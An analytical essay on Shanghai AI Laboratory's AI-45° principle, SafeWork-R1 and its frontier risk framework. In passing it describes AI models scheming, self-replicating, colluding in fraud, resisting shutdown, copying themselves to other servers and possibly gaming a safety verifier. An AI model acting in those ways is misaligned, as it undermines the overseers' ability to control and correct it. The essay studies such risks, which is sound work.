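# Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° principle and its frontier risk management framework

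## The laboratory, its partner and the idea of a frontier safety policy

The AI-45° principle is the claim that AI safety should rise in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other climbs at 45 degrees. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed it in July 2024. Its proponents call it a "Law", but it is a recommendation to developers, not an observed regularity. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of procedures for assessing how dangerous "frontier" models (the most capable of their day) are and deciding whether to release them. The laboratory has since published two rounds of tests on leading models, and the two organisations published a second version of the framework in July 2026.

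### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020 at the World AI Conference, the city's annual gathering of the AI industry, He Wei (2020) reported in *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*. The laboratory describes itself in China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* as a "national-level new-type research institute". Such institutes have state backing but more freedom than an ordinary state academy in how they hire and raise money.

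Details of the laboratory's funding are harder to find. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an entry in an anonymous online directory, lists the Shanghai city government as founder, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the AI company SenseTime as partners. It puts the annual budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan, or roughly $700 million to $1.1 billion, with heavy support from a city AI fund. These figures are estimates, reliable to an order of magnitude at most.

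Zhou came to the laboratory from industry. According to his CV on Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* page, he spent fourteen years at IBM, where he became chief scientist of the Watson Group, and then four at the online retailer JD.com, where he ran cloud computing and AI. He founded Frontis.ai in December 2021 and has been the laboratory's director and chief scientist since April 2024. He is also a professor at Tsinghua. The German research institute MERICS, in its *Profile* of the laboratory, describes him as a proponent of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) who also wants strong guardrails around it. The AI-45° principle therefore comes from someone who wants to build very capable systems and runs an institute that builds them. MERICS counts the laboratory among the frontrunners in advanced AI development in China, where state-backed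 institutes do some of the work that large technology companies do in the United States.

The laboratory has its own unit for safety work, the Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI, whose researchers wrote the main paper on the AI-45° principle. *TENG Yan*, the web page of one of the center's scientists, lists that scientist's research themes there as alignment (getting a model to act on the values and intentions its makers want it to have), evaluation, and attack and defence. MERICS reports that the laboratory has published benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on topics from toxic language to help with weapons of mass destruction, and that it leads standards work on large language models in China.

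Some of the testing is simple. In *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), Xinhua Silk Road, the state news agency's business service, describes students from three Shanghai universities putting trick questions to chatbots. One question asks for the geography of the "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, and the students watch whether the model notices that no such desert exists. Algorithms search for and rewrite such questions, and specialists refine them. By August 2025, nearly a hundred models had gone through the laboratory's testing platform, and more than 200 companies in Shanghai had taken its safety training. The article is promotional and gives no results, so these figures show how much testing and training took place, not whether the models became safer. They also show that the laboratory was already in regular contact with the kind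 of company that might use its framework.

The laboratory has semi-official standing but is not a regulator. State regulators enforce the rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023, which require providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The laboratory's standing comes from its membership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association, launched in February 2025, does not test frontier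 models itself. Several members do, including the laboratory, but the paper adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is much smaller than the laboratory and calls itself an independent social enterprise, an organisation that works like a business but for a social purpose. Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan, founded and runs it, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a speaker page from an AI conference in Singapore. Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore.

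Much of its work is diplomatic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* page, about one of its managers, mentions dealings with the United Nations and the global AI safety summits, research on AI safety in China, and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Concordia AI also tests models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform follows the models of 15 developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among them, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, as its launch post, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, sets out. (Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.)

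Concordia AI cannot issue rules as a ministry or standards committee can, and unlike the laboratory it has no frontier model to promote. Though independent, it has ties to Chinese institutions through Tse, who advises the World AI Conference on governance and is an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, according to *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event listing. He has also been affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with British roots. These connections inside and outside China make Concordia AI a natural go-between for an idea that began in American companies.

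### How a scaling policy works

A frontier safety policy is also called a scaling policy or frontier safety framework. Zhang and colleagues define it as a framework in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability.

Suppose a company worries that its next model could let a person with no training break into the control system of a waterworks. The company writes this down as a dangerous capability before the model exists. It then designs a test in which forty volunteers who know nothing about hacking attack a replica of the control system, twenty with the model's help and twenty with only a search engine.

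The policy also sets the company's response to each result. If both groups do equally badly, the company releases the model as usual. If five or more of the helped volunteers get in, and hardly any of the others, the company may offer the model only with safeguards: filters that refuse requests for such help, checks on who the customers are, and tighter security for the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. If volunteers still get in with those safeguards in place, the company delays the release, or stops training, until it has better ones.

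The order of events matters more than any of the numbers, because the company commits itself before it knows the result and before it has a finished product that would cost it money to delay. Zhang and colleagues compare such measures to fire-resistant building codes, which keep fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes, which limit the damage afterwards.

The example also has weak points. The choice of five volunteers rather than three seems arbitrary. Real attackers may be more patient than volunteers and may get more out of the model. A company that tests once a year could train a model that far exceeds the threshold before the next test, which is a reason to leave a margin and act before the threshold is reached. Actual policies differ on these points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists thresholds, the frequency of tests, and the buffers between test results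 and thresholds among the things on which developers disagree. In the basic version of the scheme, the company also designs the test, runs it on its own model and judges the results.

The first scaling policies, from Anthropic and OpenAI, appeared in late 2023 along with a primer by the research organisation METR, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). METR later compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most were from American companies, with one each from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates and none from China.

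The practice spread partly through a voluntary pledge. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Meta cited the pledge when it released its framework in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). Some governments have since gone further. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

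Framework 1.0, the July 2025 version of the Shanghai document, covers dangerous capabilities, tests and graded responses, as the waterworks example does. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an exemplar for developers to adopt, so it is not a scaling policy in the strict sense of a developer's promise about its own models. It is closer to a contract template that no one has yet signed, and it constrains a company only once that company adopts it.

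### The documents and their confusing names

The principle came before the framework. Zhou introduced the "45-degree law" on 5 July 2024, in his closing remarks at a frontier safety forum that Concordia AI hosted at the World AI Conference. This was a year before the laboratory and Concordia AI published anything together on risk management. Zhou and three co-authors then developed the slogan into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), dated 24 December 2024.

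Framework 1.0 and the first test results followed in July 2025. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) posted the assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, on 22 July and revised it four days later. It applies the framework's method of analysis to seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. A second assessment, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), is dated 15 February 2026. Framework 2.0 came out in July 2026.

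In November 2026 Concordia AI published the latest document in the series with a different partner, Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua. It is a companion to Framework 2.0 for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many of the procedures in Framework 2.0 assume the developer can still restrict access to a model or withdraw it, which is not true once the weights are public.

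These texts are easy to confuse. Both assessments have the framework's title with "in Practice" added. The February 2026 assessment is also labelled "Version 1.5", which refers to the version of the test report; there is no Framework 1.5. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group, lists the framework and the reports one above the other on its *Publications* page. Concordia AI also launched a "v2.0" of its monitoring platform in the same month as Framework 2.0.

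The AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document from the Chinese state, has a similar name and its own version numbers. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which sets China's cybersecurity standards.

| Title | Issued by | Contents | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Procedures for developers | 1.0 (July 2025), 2.0 (July 2026) |
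| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Test results | July 2025, "1.5" (February 2026) |
| Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework | Concordia AI and Z.AI | Companion to Framework 2.0 | November 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | State guidance on AI risks | 1.0 (September 2024), 2.0 (September 2025), 3.0 (September 2026) |

The TC260 framework is not binding either, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as the foundation for later Chinese standards. It covers a wider range of risks than the Shanghai framework, including risks inherent in the technology, risks from its applications and risks to society at large. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read its second version as a sign of growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, so the two documents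 overlap in subject.

Wang Yingchun, who co-wrote the paper on the AI-45° principle, also wrote a commentary on the TC260 framework for the Cyberspace Administration's website, praising its shift towards keeping technology under human control as a "major leap", China Daily reported. Tse and colleagues mix up the framework's version numbers, discussing version 2.0 in their text but listing version 3.0 in their bibliography.

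## The AI-45° principle: what it claims and whether it can be followed

### The speech and the paper

Zhou first presented the principle on 4 July 2024 in a keynote at the World AI Conference, and repeated it the next day at Concordia AI's forum. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) covered the keynote for a Shanghai newspaper in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'smart' and trustworthy").

Zhou showed a graph with AI's technical capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. He said capability was growing exponentially. Under safety, he listed red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points), safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He called this work fragmented and complained that it came too late, after developers had built the model. He said this left AI development limping, and argued that over the long term it should run roughly along the 45° line.

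AI is below that line when its capability has outrun its safety, and above it when safety is ahead. Zhou accepted short-term swings to either side but argued that AI should not stay below the line for long, or above it, since staying above would hold back development and industrial use. Zhou did not specify how long is too long. Most safety proposals set only a minimum, but this one also sets a maximum, at least on paper.

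In the December 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues restate the idea as a guiding principle that capability and safety should advance at the same rate, with some flexibility within a defined range. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper that Zhou co-wrote, adapts the graph and explains two other kinds of line on it. Yellow lines give early warning that capability has begun to outpace safety. Red lines stand for irreversible, catastrophic risks that developers must never let a system reach. (The framework uses both terms in a more detailed sense.) According to the 2025 paper, long dips below the diagonal raise the risk of "catastrophic misalignment", while rising above it may needlessly stall innovation.

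### Spending, research or test scores

"Safety should keep pace with capability" could refer to spending on safety, safety research, or the measured safety of models. Each of these can increase without the others. A government could triple its safety budget and get nothing useful for the money. Researchers could produce excellent methods that no company uses. A model could do better on safety tests because the tests had become easier.

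Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes Zhou as saying that only 1 percent of investment goes to "AI security" (Chinese has one word for safety and security). According to Concordia AI, he also called for balancing investments in his forum remarks. If the 45° line were a budget rule, half of all AI investment would have to go to safety, fifty times the share he quoted, and Zhou did not propose that. Among the other speakers at the forum, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, suggested giving safety 10% of research and development, and Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suggested a third. In his keynote, Zhou said that safety lags because it is short of talent, computing power and commercial interest, but the graph's vertical axis measures something else.

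He put a set of techniques there, which fits the research reading best. So does Wang Yingchun's explanation at the forum, which described capabilities and safety measures advancing at a ratio of about 1:1. On this reading, the principle is about a whole field, so no single company can obey or break it.

By 2025 the laboratory's researchers were using the principle differently, to compare models' measured capability and safety. Sun and colleagues plot leading models' capability scores against their safety scores, using data from the website aiben.ch, and treat the gap between the two as the imbalance that the principle is meant to correct. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a technical report on a model the laboratory trained to be both safer and more capable, plots the model's two scores at successive points in training and says that it has achieved the "Law".

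So the 2024 texts mostly support the research reading, with spending as the reason for the lag, and the 2025 texts support the reading about measured safety. The later version has the most problems. It is also more demanding, because a developer could in principle check its own model against it and find a failure.

### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

Yang and colleagues pair the principle with a classification of safety research that they call the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. The name honours the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions about cause and effect onto three rungs. The lowest rung, association, covers questions such as whether people who take a medicine tend to recover. The middle rung, intervention, covers questions such as what would happen if a doctor gave the medicine to everybody. The top rung, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened had things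 been different, such as whether a particular patient who took the medicine and recovered would have recovered without it.

The ladder for AI has three corresponding layers. The lowest is approximate alignment, which covers most of what developers do today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Sun and colleagues call such methods correlation-based, because the model learns which answers tend to win approval, and static, because it needs more training when attackers invent a new trick.

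The middle layer is the intervenable one, where people can change what a system does. One technique is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A researcher might find internal signals that become active whenever a model gives dangerous instructions, switch those signals off, and see whether the instructions stop. The layer also includes tools that monitor a system and halt it when its output crosses a threshold.

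The top layer is the reflectable layer, where a system examines the effects of its own behaviour. Zhou's examples in the keynote were value-based training, causal interpretability and counterfactual reasoning. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to free up space on a company's server. Before deleting an old folder, a reflective agent would work out who might lose their files, and ask first. In July 2024 Zhou thought the field was mostly on the lowest layer, with some attempts at the middle one.

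Yang and colleagues add five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. An AI system in a hospital might have to read a scan correctly, reason soundly from it to a diagnosis, choose a treatment, manage a ward's medicines overnight without supervision, and work with staff and other AI systems. These levels describe what people rely on a system to do, whereas the layers describe the methods that make it reliable. Sun and colleagues later published a different list of five, which keeps the alignment and intervention layers and divides reflection into three. In those three, a system first imitates safe reasoning, then adapts its own safety mechanisms as threats change, and at the highest level can prove mathematically that its safety guarantees hold.

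The layers borrow mainly the structure of Pearl's ladder. In Pearl's work, it is a mathematical result that information from a lower rung, however much a researcher collects, cannot in general answer a question on a higher one. No such result shows that preference training can never make a model safe enough, or that a model that reflects is safer than one that people can reliably switch off. An agent that is good at foreseeing the consequences of its actions may also be good at foreseeing how to get around a rule. Reflection is also a capability, so a model that reaches the top layer moves along both the capability and safety axes of Zhou's graph. This supports the claim that the two can rise together, but makes it harder to decide which of them to credit.

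### Does safety lag, and why would that be dangerous?

The argument for the principle needs four premises: safety lags behind capability, the lag is dangerous, capability and safety can be measured on comparable scales, and the two can rise together.

The evidence that safety lags behind capability is weaker than proponents of this claim suggest, although the claim may well be right. Zhou gives no source for his figure of 1 percent and doesn't say what he counts as safety. The chart from Sun and colleagues shows much higher capability scores than safety scores for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but the two scores come from different tests. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that safety is behind, since the safety tests may have been harder.

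The laboratory's own publications illustrate the problem. *SafeWork-R1*, from July 2025, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 an average of 75.3 on safety and 72.6 on general capability, which puts it slightly above the diagonal. In the chart that Sun and colleagues published that September, Claude 4 is well below the diagonal.

Cases where one quantity rises while the other falls are better evidence, because they don't require a common scale. *SafeWork-R1* includes one small example. On questions that require searching for information, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 49% of the time, compared with 36% for the older GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 also gave confident wrong answers 46% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. The newer model was more capable on these questions but misled its users more often.

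At the 2024 forum, a panel including the Berkeley professor Dawn Song and the laboratory's Shao Jing agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. All of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier.

Zhou first discussed the dangers of data leaks, forged content, bias and job losses, then turned to AI escaping human control, which he introduced through science fiction films. He said most of these risks were still potential. He also cited the 2023 open letter in which hundreds of scientists and public figures ranked the risks of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

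None of that explains why the gap between safety and capability should matter more than the level of safety. I think most people in the field would agree that it matters more because how much safety a system needs depends on what it can do. A system that can hack a waterworks needs a filter against requests to do so, while a chatbot that cannot write working code does not.

That makes the second premise plausible, but it doesn't imply a one-to-one ratio. Suppose a company's agents do a thousand unsupervised jobs a day and one job in a thousand ends in an accident, which makes one accident a day. If the agents improve and customers trust them with a million jobs a day, the company has to make them a thousand times more reliable to stay at one accident a day. If the agents have also moved from booking meetings to running machinery, each accident is worse, and even that improvement is too small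 to keep the total harm from rising. Safety might have to rise much faster than capability, in which case a developer who kept to the 45° line would fall behind on safety.

### The angle depends on the scale

An angle on a graph means something only when both axes use the same unit. A road that rises one metre for every metre forward climbs at 45°, whether both distances are measured in metres or feet. Capability and safety have no shared unit, so the angle depends on the scale someone chooses for each.

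The scores that *SafeWork-R1* gives for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show how much depends on this. The capability score, an average over five tests on subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning about images, rises from 49.3 for GPT-4o to 64.6 for GPT-4.1. The safety score, an average over four tests, rises from 68.7 to 84.1. The tangent of the angle is the gain in safety divided by the gain in capability.

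| Way of counting the gain | Capability | Safety | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15.3 | 15.4 | 45° |
| Gain as a share of the old score | 31% | 22% | 36° |
| Share of old failures eliminated | 30% | 49% | 58° |

OpenAI followed the AI-45° principle almost perfectly when progress is measured in percentage points, though presumably without trying to. Safety fell behind capability when measured by growth relative to the old score, which is how Shanghai AI Laboratory reports its headline results for SafeWork-R1, but pulled ahead when measured by failures eliminated, which is how an engineer might think about accidents. Every row uses the same two models and the same answers, and each of these scales is legitimate and in common use.

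The slope depends on the choice of tests as much as on the arithmetic. *SafeWork-R1* also reports an average score for how well each model's answers fit human values, and the newer GPT-4.1 scores slightly lower than GPT-4o, at 53.0 against 55.5. With that average on the vertical axis, the line from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 slopes downwards.

The models' positions on the graph pose a further problem, separate from the direction in which they move. Both OpenAI models have safety scores about 19 points above their capability scores. Read literally, the principle together with these scores would imply that OpenAI had been too careful and should let capability catch up. Nobody at the laboratory draws that conclusion, and they are right not to. A safety score in per cent also cannot exceed 100, so it cannot keep pace indefinitely with capability, which Zhou described as growing exponentially.

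A panel of experts could give the 45° line a meaning by agreeing on how much safety is enough at each level of capability, then marking the axes so that "enough" always falls on the diagonal. But the requirements would come entirely from the panel's list, and the line would only be a way of drawing it. A list of safeguards matched to levels of capability is more or less a scaling policy.

### SafeWork-R1: can safety and capability rise together?

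The laboratory has tried hardest to test the fourth premise. Many researchers regard safety and capability as conflicting goals, and some have found that safety training makes a model reason worse, an effect known as the "safety tax". If this effect were always large, no developer could improve safety and capability together along the 45° line.

The laboratory's engineers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes both text and images, and trained it further in four stages. In the first, it learned to imitate long chains of reasoning, many of which came from stronger models. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage trained general ability alone at first, then general ability, safety and values together. The third stage rewarded shorter reasoning, because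 reasoning models often work through dangerous details before giving a harmless final answer. In the last stage, the model learned to search for information and to report how confident it was.

Three models, which the laboratory trained for the purpose and calls verifiers, did much of the grading. One grades safety, another values and the third knowledge. The knowledge verifier marks down correct answers that the model being graded gave without confidence, treating them as lucky guesses.

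The engineers trained general ability before safety because a model tends to forget its safety training when it later trains on hard problems. They also observed that a more capable model understands instructions better and so avoids more unsafe answers. This order is compatible with the principle, since Zhou allows short-term departures, but it fits oddly with his complaint that safety work always comes second.

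| Measure (per cent) | Alibaba's original | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Human values, average | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| Harmless answers under attacks over several turns | 60.6 | 90.2 |
| General capability, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Following instructions (the IFEval test) | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Search answers that were wrong but certain (lower is better) | 43 | 8 |

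These safety gains are large, and SafeWork-R1 did not make them by refusing everything. It answered 99.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, one of the four safety tests, up from 91.2%. About half of the rise in the safety average comes from another test, SIUO, in which a harmless picture and a harmless question become risky in combination, such as a photograph of a roof edge and a request for tips on a striking pose. The SIUO score rose from 38.2 to 90.5. The report's abstract gives the overall safety gain as 46.54%, which must be a relative figure, because the average in the report's table rises by 25.8 points, or 41% of the starting score.

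The capability results are more mixed. SafeWork-R1's average score over five tests rose by 7.7 points, but that average leaves out IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. SafeWork-R1 lost 11.4 points on IFEval. The report describes this as "no significant drop", but most users would notice it. Including IFEval cuts the average gain to about 4.5 points.

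The results under attack have a different weakness. The laboratory tried to trick the model into harmful answers and used its safety verifier to count how often the attempts succeeded. The same verifier had provided rewards during training, so the model could have learned what kinds of answers it scores highly. The laboratory reports that its researchers read some of the conversations and found that when SafeWork-R1 did give harmful content, the verifier's scores did not reflect it. The 90.2% is therefore probably too high, but it is not known by how much.

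I think a missing comparison matters more. The table compares SafeWork-R1 with Alibaba's original, but the training included much material unrelated to safety, such as advanced mathematics and reasoning copied from stronger models. Some of the capability gain surely came from that material. To find out whether safety training reduced capability, one would need a copy of the model given the same reasoning training but no safety training. If that copy had gained fifteen points, the safety training would have removed about half of the possible improvement, and both scores would still have gone up.

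SafeWork-R1 shows that safety and capability scores can both rise in one training run, at least on most tests and from this starting point. The laboratory repeated the recipe on three other models, which makes a fluke less likely but does not establish that safety comes without trade-offs. The tests mostly measure whether a model says harmful things to a user, so they don't show whether the same would hold for an agent that works alone for days or a system that might resist being switched off.

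The model also did not follow the 45° line. Its safety score rose by 25.8 points and its capability score by 7.7, an angle of about 73°, which took it from two points above the line to twenty above. If the upper limit in Zhou's principle applied to these scores, the laboratory's own showcase model would count as too safe.

### What a fixed limit leaves out

A developer could skip the graph and adopt a fixed limit, as in the waterworks example, where five successful volunteers were enough for the company to restrict its model. What would the AI-45° principle add?

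A company might build a model that is much better than its last one at everything, including refusing dangerous requests, so that capability and safety have risen equally by the company's chosen measures. In the test, seven volunteers get into the waterworks. The fixed limit, which is clearly the better guide here, requires the company to hold the model back even though it is doing well by the principle.

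Now suppose a company has a modest model that helps nobody break into anything. The model's capability has doubled in two years, but the company's two safety engineers are still using the methods they started with. The model isn't near any fixed limit, so such a limit gives the company no reason to act. But safety research is slow, and a company that waits until its model fails the waterworks test will need methods that nobody has developed. The real use of the principle, it seems to me, is to give companies a reason to start early.

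The principle and a fixed limit also differ over a company that spends lavishly to make a simple translation model safe. A fixed limit allows this, while the principle implies that the company should eventually move some of its safety staff to other work. Whether that is good advice depends on whether anyone can tell when a model is safe enough, which is again the problem of scales.

The AI-45° graph also includes red lines, apparently because a diagonal cannot stop anything by itself. Zhou's Tsinghua page describes the laboratory's July 2025 assessment as "guided by" the AI-45° principle, but the assessment sorts risks into red, yellow and green zones, which doesn't require an angle.

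Sun and colleagues go further toward fixed limits. In their procedure, a developer first verifies that a system is within a defined safety margin. With each upgrade, the developer must bring the system back within that margin through simulated attacks and further training. If the first version is safe and every upgrade preserves safety, all later versions are safe too, as in a proof by induction. When a system shows red-line behaviour or a new kind of risk appears, the developer halts the system, redefines the margin and rebuilds from a verifiable version.

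The logic is fine, but the procedure depends entirely on the developer being able to verify each upgrade. Verifiable safety is the highest of the five levels in the paper's ranking of safety methods and the furthest from current practice, so the procedure requires from the start what developers would reach only at the last level.

### A direction, and the case for timing

Defenders of the principle have a reasonable answer to most of these objections: Zhou meant to give a direction rather than a measurement. In the keynote he said "roughly" and "long-term", and Wang said "approximately". Xinhua Silk Road praises the principle as an expression of the "Oriental philosophy" of dynamic balance. A rule can be useful without a unit of measurement. "Don't let work crowd out your family" has none, but it is still good advice for someone who works late every night. If safety really gets 1 percent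 of investment, almost any scale would show that it needs more.

I find this convincing as a defence of the 2024 speech. But if nobody can measure the angle, nobody can show that a company has departed from it, and any company can say that it is on the line. This leaves critics little to refute, which may be one reason they seem to have published little about the principle itself. The defence also does not cover researchers who plot scores on the graph and announce that they have achieved the "Law". Xinhua Silk Road takes both positions in one sentence, crediting the approach with "scientific standards" for measuring the boundaries of governance before turning to philosophy.

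Zhou has more recently emphasized timing. Sun and colleagues contrast "Make AI Safe", where developers build a model and then fix it, with "Make Safe AI", where they design for safety from the beginning. Zhou made a similar case in 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he argued that companies build their models first and add guardrails later, and that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought.

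This was already part of the 2024 keynote, and it may be the most useful part. A regulator can ask a company when its safety team joined a project, what the team tested before training began, and whether the team ever changed the design. The answers could show that the company fell short, which a regulator could not establish by trying to measure a 45° angle. The laboratory would have some trouble answering these questions well for SafeWork-R1, because it took a finished model from another company and made it safer afterwards.

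## Red lines, yellow lines and how the framework sets them

Zhou's graph has red and yellow lines but does not show a developer where to draw them. The framework sets out a procedure for this in six stages, which Framework 1.0 introduced and Framework 2.0 kept:

1. **Risk identification:** the developer works out what could go wrong.
2. **Risk thresholds:** the developer settles which outcomes are unacceptable and which signs would give early warning of them.
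3. **Risk analysis:** the developer tests the model and studies how people will use it, to find out whether it has crossed a yellow line.
4. **Risk evaluation:** the developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Risk mitigation:** the developer reduces the risk, for instance by limiting who can use the model.
6. **Risk governance:** the company decides who is responsible for all this and how outsiders can check it.

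The last three stages determine what happens to a model, but they are only as good as the first three.

### Sorting risks by their source

On its web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory sorts risks into four categories by where the danger comes from. Its July 2025 assessment tests seven areas, which fall under three of those categories.

| Kind of risk | Where the danger comes from | Areas tested |
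|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People who set out to do harm | Cyber offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion and manipulation |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine human control | Scheming; uncontrolled AI research and development; self-replication |
| Accident | Mistakes by operators or by the model | None |
| Systemic | A poor fit between AI and existing institutions | Collusion between AI agents |

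Loss of control can be active, when a system works against the people in charge of it, or passive, when people gradually oversee it less. For example, a bank might passively lose control by letting an AI approve loans for so many years that none of its staff could take the work back. The laboratory's three loss-of-control tests cover only the active kind, so a model could pass all three while its users oversaw it less and less.

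Accident risks arise in safety-critical systems such as power grids, where one failure can set off others. The cell in the table is probably empty because such accidents depend on the particular grid and its operators, which a laboratory cannot easily reproduce when it tests a model in isolation.

Risks can also be classified by their impact, as in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which has separate classes for information integrity, critical systems, and catastrophic and existential harm, among others. A flood of AI-written fake news before an election would count there as a risk to information integrity, but it is misuse in the laboratory's scheme because of who causes it.

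Sorting risks by source is useful because the source largely determines the defence. Checking customers' identities helps against criminals but not against a model that resists being switched off. The drawback is that a single incident can have more than one source. If a thief orders an AI agent to steal passwords, and the agent copies itself to another server to finish the job, the incident belongs under both misuse and loss of control.

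### Outcomes and warnings

Tse and colleagues' open-weight companion adopts the lines of Framework 2.0. It defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators that call for stronger safety and security measures. The laboratory's July 2025 assessment uses "yellow lines" slightly differently, to mean the concrete threat scenarios that could lead to a red-line outcome. The two definitions are compatible because an indicator shows that a model can now do the hard part of a scenario that leads to the unacceptable outcome.

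A red line could also be a limit on what an AI system is able to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, took this approach in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The statement rules out any AI system able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A model with that ability breaks this rule even if it never leaves a locked laboratory, though it would not necessarily break a rule about outcomes, because nobody outside could use it.

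But a red line is no use as a limit once the outcome has happened and a city, say, has lost its water supply. The developer has to judge in advance whether a model could realistically bring the outcome about, and in practice "red line" comes to refer to that judgement. Tse and colleagues themselves write of a model crossing a red line, though strictly speaking only events can cross one.

### Environment, threat source and capability

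The framework's method for making this judgement is E-T-C analysis, which considers three things together.

The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which a model works, including its users, the law, the equipment connected to it and whatever oversight exists. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This may be a criminal, but it may also be a careless operator, biased training data or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the scenario to happen, judged without additional safeguards. Within C, Tse and colleagues pay most attention to bottleneck capabilities, the abilities that do most to decide whether the harm can happen at all. (The companion also adds a fourth dimension, society's resilience to harm.)

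How dangerous a capability is depends on the setting in which it is used. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to people who want to rob a bank as it is to the bank's security team. In the July 2025 assessment, the laboratory tested for collusion by measuring how well groups of AI agents commit fraud together. It did not assign the result to a zone, explaining that this risk cannot be assessed from the relationship between capability and risk alone.

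### The waterworks, step by step

The waterworks from the example of a scaling policy can show how the parts fit together. All the numbers here are invented.

In the scenario, a criminal gang wants to shut down a city's water supply and demand a ransom. The red line is the city losing its water. To cause this, the gang must complete four steps: find a computer at the waterworks that it can reach from the internet (a 90% chance); write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in (1%); get from that computer to the one that controls the pumps (50%); and operate the pumps (60%). If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.27%.

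| Attacker and conditions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Gang without AI | 0.27% |
| Gang with a model that always finds a reachable computer | 0.30% |
| Gang with a model that raises the exploit step to 50% | 13.5% |
| The same gang and model, but pumps almost cut off from the network (third step 0.1%) | 0.027% |
| State hackers without AI (exploit step 80%) | 21.6% |
| State hackers with the model (exploit step 90%) | 24.3% |

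Perfecting the gang's search for targets barely helps it because the bottleneck is writing the exploit. A model that can do that makes the gang fifty times as likely to succeed. The last three rows show why evaluators also need E and T. Once the pumps are separated from the network, the gang is less likely to succeed with the model than it was without one when they were connected. The state hackers are more dangerous than the gang, but the model adds little to what they can already do.

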